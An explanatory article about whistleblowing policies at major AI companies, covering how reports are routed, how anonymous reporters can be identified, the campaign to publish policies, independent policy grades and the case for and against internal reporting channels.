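At OpenAI, Compliance decides whether a safety concern reaches the board. AIWI found no way for the person who raised the concern to take it directly to the Safety and Security Committee if they disagree with the outcome, and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. SB 53 requires quarterly reports to directors, which should help with the risks the law covers.

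It also matters which department runs the channel. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises people to be wary of channels run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest and don't have to pass a complaint to the government. OpenAI has moved the leading role from Legal to Compliance but has not explained how independent Compliance is.

An outside company that hosts a reporting hotline can keep a reporter's details from her employer, but the employer still reads the report and decides what to do. OpenAI's Integrity Line and Meta's SpeakUp both use a service sold by EQS, a German software company. Anthropic and Google use products from its American competitor NAVEX. SpeakUp also takes anonymous reports by phone, according to Meta's *Keep Building Better*.

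### Feedback and published figures

An employee who reports a concern needs feedback to know when to stop waiting. If she hears nothing for two months, she can't tell whether the company has fixed the problem, rejected her report or lost it, and she may go to a regulator about something that engineers repaired weeks ago. A short reply describing what the company did, such as "we reran the test and postponed the launch", would prevent that, but telling her only that it had "reviewed" her concern would leave her still unsure.

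None of the five companies publishes regular figures on how people use its channel. Many companies in other industries do. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited in AIWI's *AI Companies*, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Among AI developers, Anthropic has come closest to publishing such figures. It has promised to monitor how well its policy works, and it informally shared some information about use of the channel during a review with METR.

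The number of reports is hard to interpret alone, but what later happens to the people who made them can be informative, even at a small company. Suppose 20 people use a channel in one year and five of them have left a year later, at a company where 10% of employees normally leave each year. Chance alone would produce five or more departures only about 4% of the time. Some of the five may have left because they were unhappy rather than because they were forced out, but a director who saw the figure would have good reason to ask why they left.

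### Six people and an unsigned report

OpenAI tells staff that if they report anonymously through the Integrity Line, it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". That may well be true of the hotline's own records, but if an employee opens the hotline's website on her work laptop, its monitoring software may record the site's address, the time and her login.

Suppose a company of 3,000 people receives an unsigned report that quotes a manager's remark about a failed test, made in a meeting with six of his staff. If none of the six repeated the remark, the company can tell without checking any logs that one of them wrote the report, and each has a 1 in 6 chance of being the author.

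Now suppose half of anonymous reporters use a work laptop, and on any given day 0.3% of other employees open the hotline's website for another reason, such as a training course. If the records show that exactly one of the six opened it that Tuesday, the chance that this person wrote the report rises from 17% to more than 98%.

If she had used her own phone on a mobile network, the laptop records would have shown nothing, but she would still have been one of six possible authors. If she had left out the manager's remark and described only the test result, which 40 people knew, there would have been 40 possible authors. The report would also have been weaker, because the remark was the evidence that the manager knew about the failure.

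The investigator's questions can narrow the group further. If he asks through the hotline whether she watched the test or only read about it, her answer may rule out three of the six. If she replies while the other two remaining people are on a flight, she has identified herself. Alphabet says it can't contact anonymous reporters at all, so at Google she has to return to the helpline to check for questions, and a work laptop could record each return visit.

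The manager may not need any of this evidence to work out who made the report. When Compliance asks him for the records of one failed test, he learns that somebody has complained, and he will probably remember who objected in the meeting. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first. That is sensible in most cases, but an employee who does this and later reports anonymously has already told her colleagues her views, which can make her easier to identify.

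A company can make it harder for a manager to work out which employee reported a concern. If the report is about a test, investigators could request the records of ten tests instead of one, so that the manager doesn't know which test prompted the request. The company could also stop its monitoring software from recording visits to the reporting hotline.

### The campaign for publication

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign calling on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then figures on how well those policies work. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees and legal scholars. AIWI argues that the policies contain no trade secrets. It quotes an employee who knew little about their company's procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". According to a former insider, managers would automatically learn when an employee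 took the training on internal whistleblowing. Publishing the policies deals with this problem well because employees can read them at home.

OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The 13-page replacement came 11 days after SB 53 took effect. It added the deadlines for misconduct, the separate route for AI safety, and a statement that staff can report breaches of SB 53 to the California attorney general's hotline. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations and judged that the new version at least partly met eight, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. The new version leaves out some of what SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report and a yearly notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may do these things anyway, and the law requires them whether or not the policy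 mentions them.

Anthropic published its policy two weeks before SB 53 took effect. In early 2026 it added more ways to report, including a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Meta's planned procedure will cover any "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, a phrase that also appears in SB 53. The law therefore probably influenced all three companies, although it doesn't require them to publish their policies. When OpenAI's new version appeared, Drew wrote in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that it could put pressure on other companies to follow. By June, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not done so.

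The most detailed independent grading is the Future of Life Institute's, which scored each company's policy out of ten on 29 criteria. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The differences between the top three mean very little. Google's score depends heavily on survey answers about internal policies that outsiders can't read, so Google, which has no public whistleblowing policy, finished ahead of OpenAI, whose policy AIWI considers the most comprehensive.

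At least one of OpenAI's scores also looks wrong. The institute gave the company zero on whether investigators and anonymous reporters can write to each other, although OpenAI's policy plainly allows it. It had given OpenAI ten on the same point in Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). A ten here too would have raised OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's.

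### Are internal channels faster and safer?

Companies have a good case for asking staff to report internally first. A manager can postpone a launch the same afternoon, while an attorney general's office would first have to find an expert and demand the records. OpenAI describes judging a safety concern as "a high context endeavor", and colleagues who built a system often understand it better than an official would. Reporting internally also avoids spreading hazardous information or trade secrets.

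Some evidence from outside AI supports internal reporting channels. In a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, about a third of those that had lost money through misconduct had uncovered over 80% of the losses through their reporting channels. EQS sells software for such channels, so there is reason for some caution about its figures. At Google's British business, Victoria Woodall reported a manager who had shown clients a nude photograph of his wife, and he later lost his job for gross misconduct. She also claimed Google had retaliated against her, but an employment tribunal dismissed her claims.

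A company can more easily act against one badly behaved manager than give up a product it wants to sell. Safety staff at X and xAI "repeatedly warned management" that the companies' AI tools could produce sexual images of children, according to former employees whose accounts AIWI summarises. For most of 2025 the safety team had only two or three people. The *Washington Post* published the story in February 2026, and French police raided xAI's offices within days. The police had probably planned the raid already, so the article may not have prompted it, but the internal warnings had apparently achieved little.

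An internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal department, engineers and chief ethicist had all approved it. Legal is one of the reporting routes in Meta's code of conduct, so an employee who used that route would have been complaining to a department that had approved the document. Meta revised the document after Reuters reported on it in August 2025. AIWI's account doesn't mention anyone objecting internally first, so the case is evidence that publicity worked but doesn't show that Meta's internal channel failed.

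An internal reporting channel also depends on the evidence surviving. Sattizahn (2025) told the US Senate that he and five other current and former Meta researchers had accused the company of manipulating research on children's safety and deleting data to hide what it knew. A Meta spokeswoman said the researchers had "stitched together" examples to fit a false narrative. Savage (2025) disputed that description in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. If the researchers are right, even an honest investigator checking the files later would have found less evidence than they had seen.

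Publicly reported cases can't show how often internal channels fail, because the public rarely hears about the successes. Suppose staff send 100 internal warnings and the company deals properly with 90. If the senders of three of the other ten go to a newspaper, outsiders will see three failures and no successes. Companies could correct this impression by publishing figures. Until they do, they can hardly expect outsiders to believe them when they say the channels work.

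Internal reporting may also be riskier for the employee. AIWI cites SEC figures in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, but 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had. The two figures describe different groups, so they don't show how much greater the risk is. Part of the difference is also to be expected, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

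Whether an employee should use an internal channel depends partly on what senior managers already know, and AIWI advises employees to consider this before they report. If a test result hasn't reached the managers who would act on it, an internal report is probably the quickest way to get it to them. If they have seen the result and approved the launch anyway, a second report to them will achieve little, and they will learn who is unhappy. The employee would do better to write to a director or the attorney general. OpenAI's staff can write to either without telling the company first, and they can also use the internal channel the same day.
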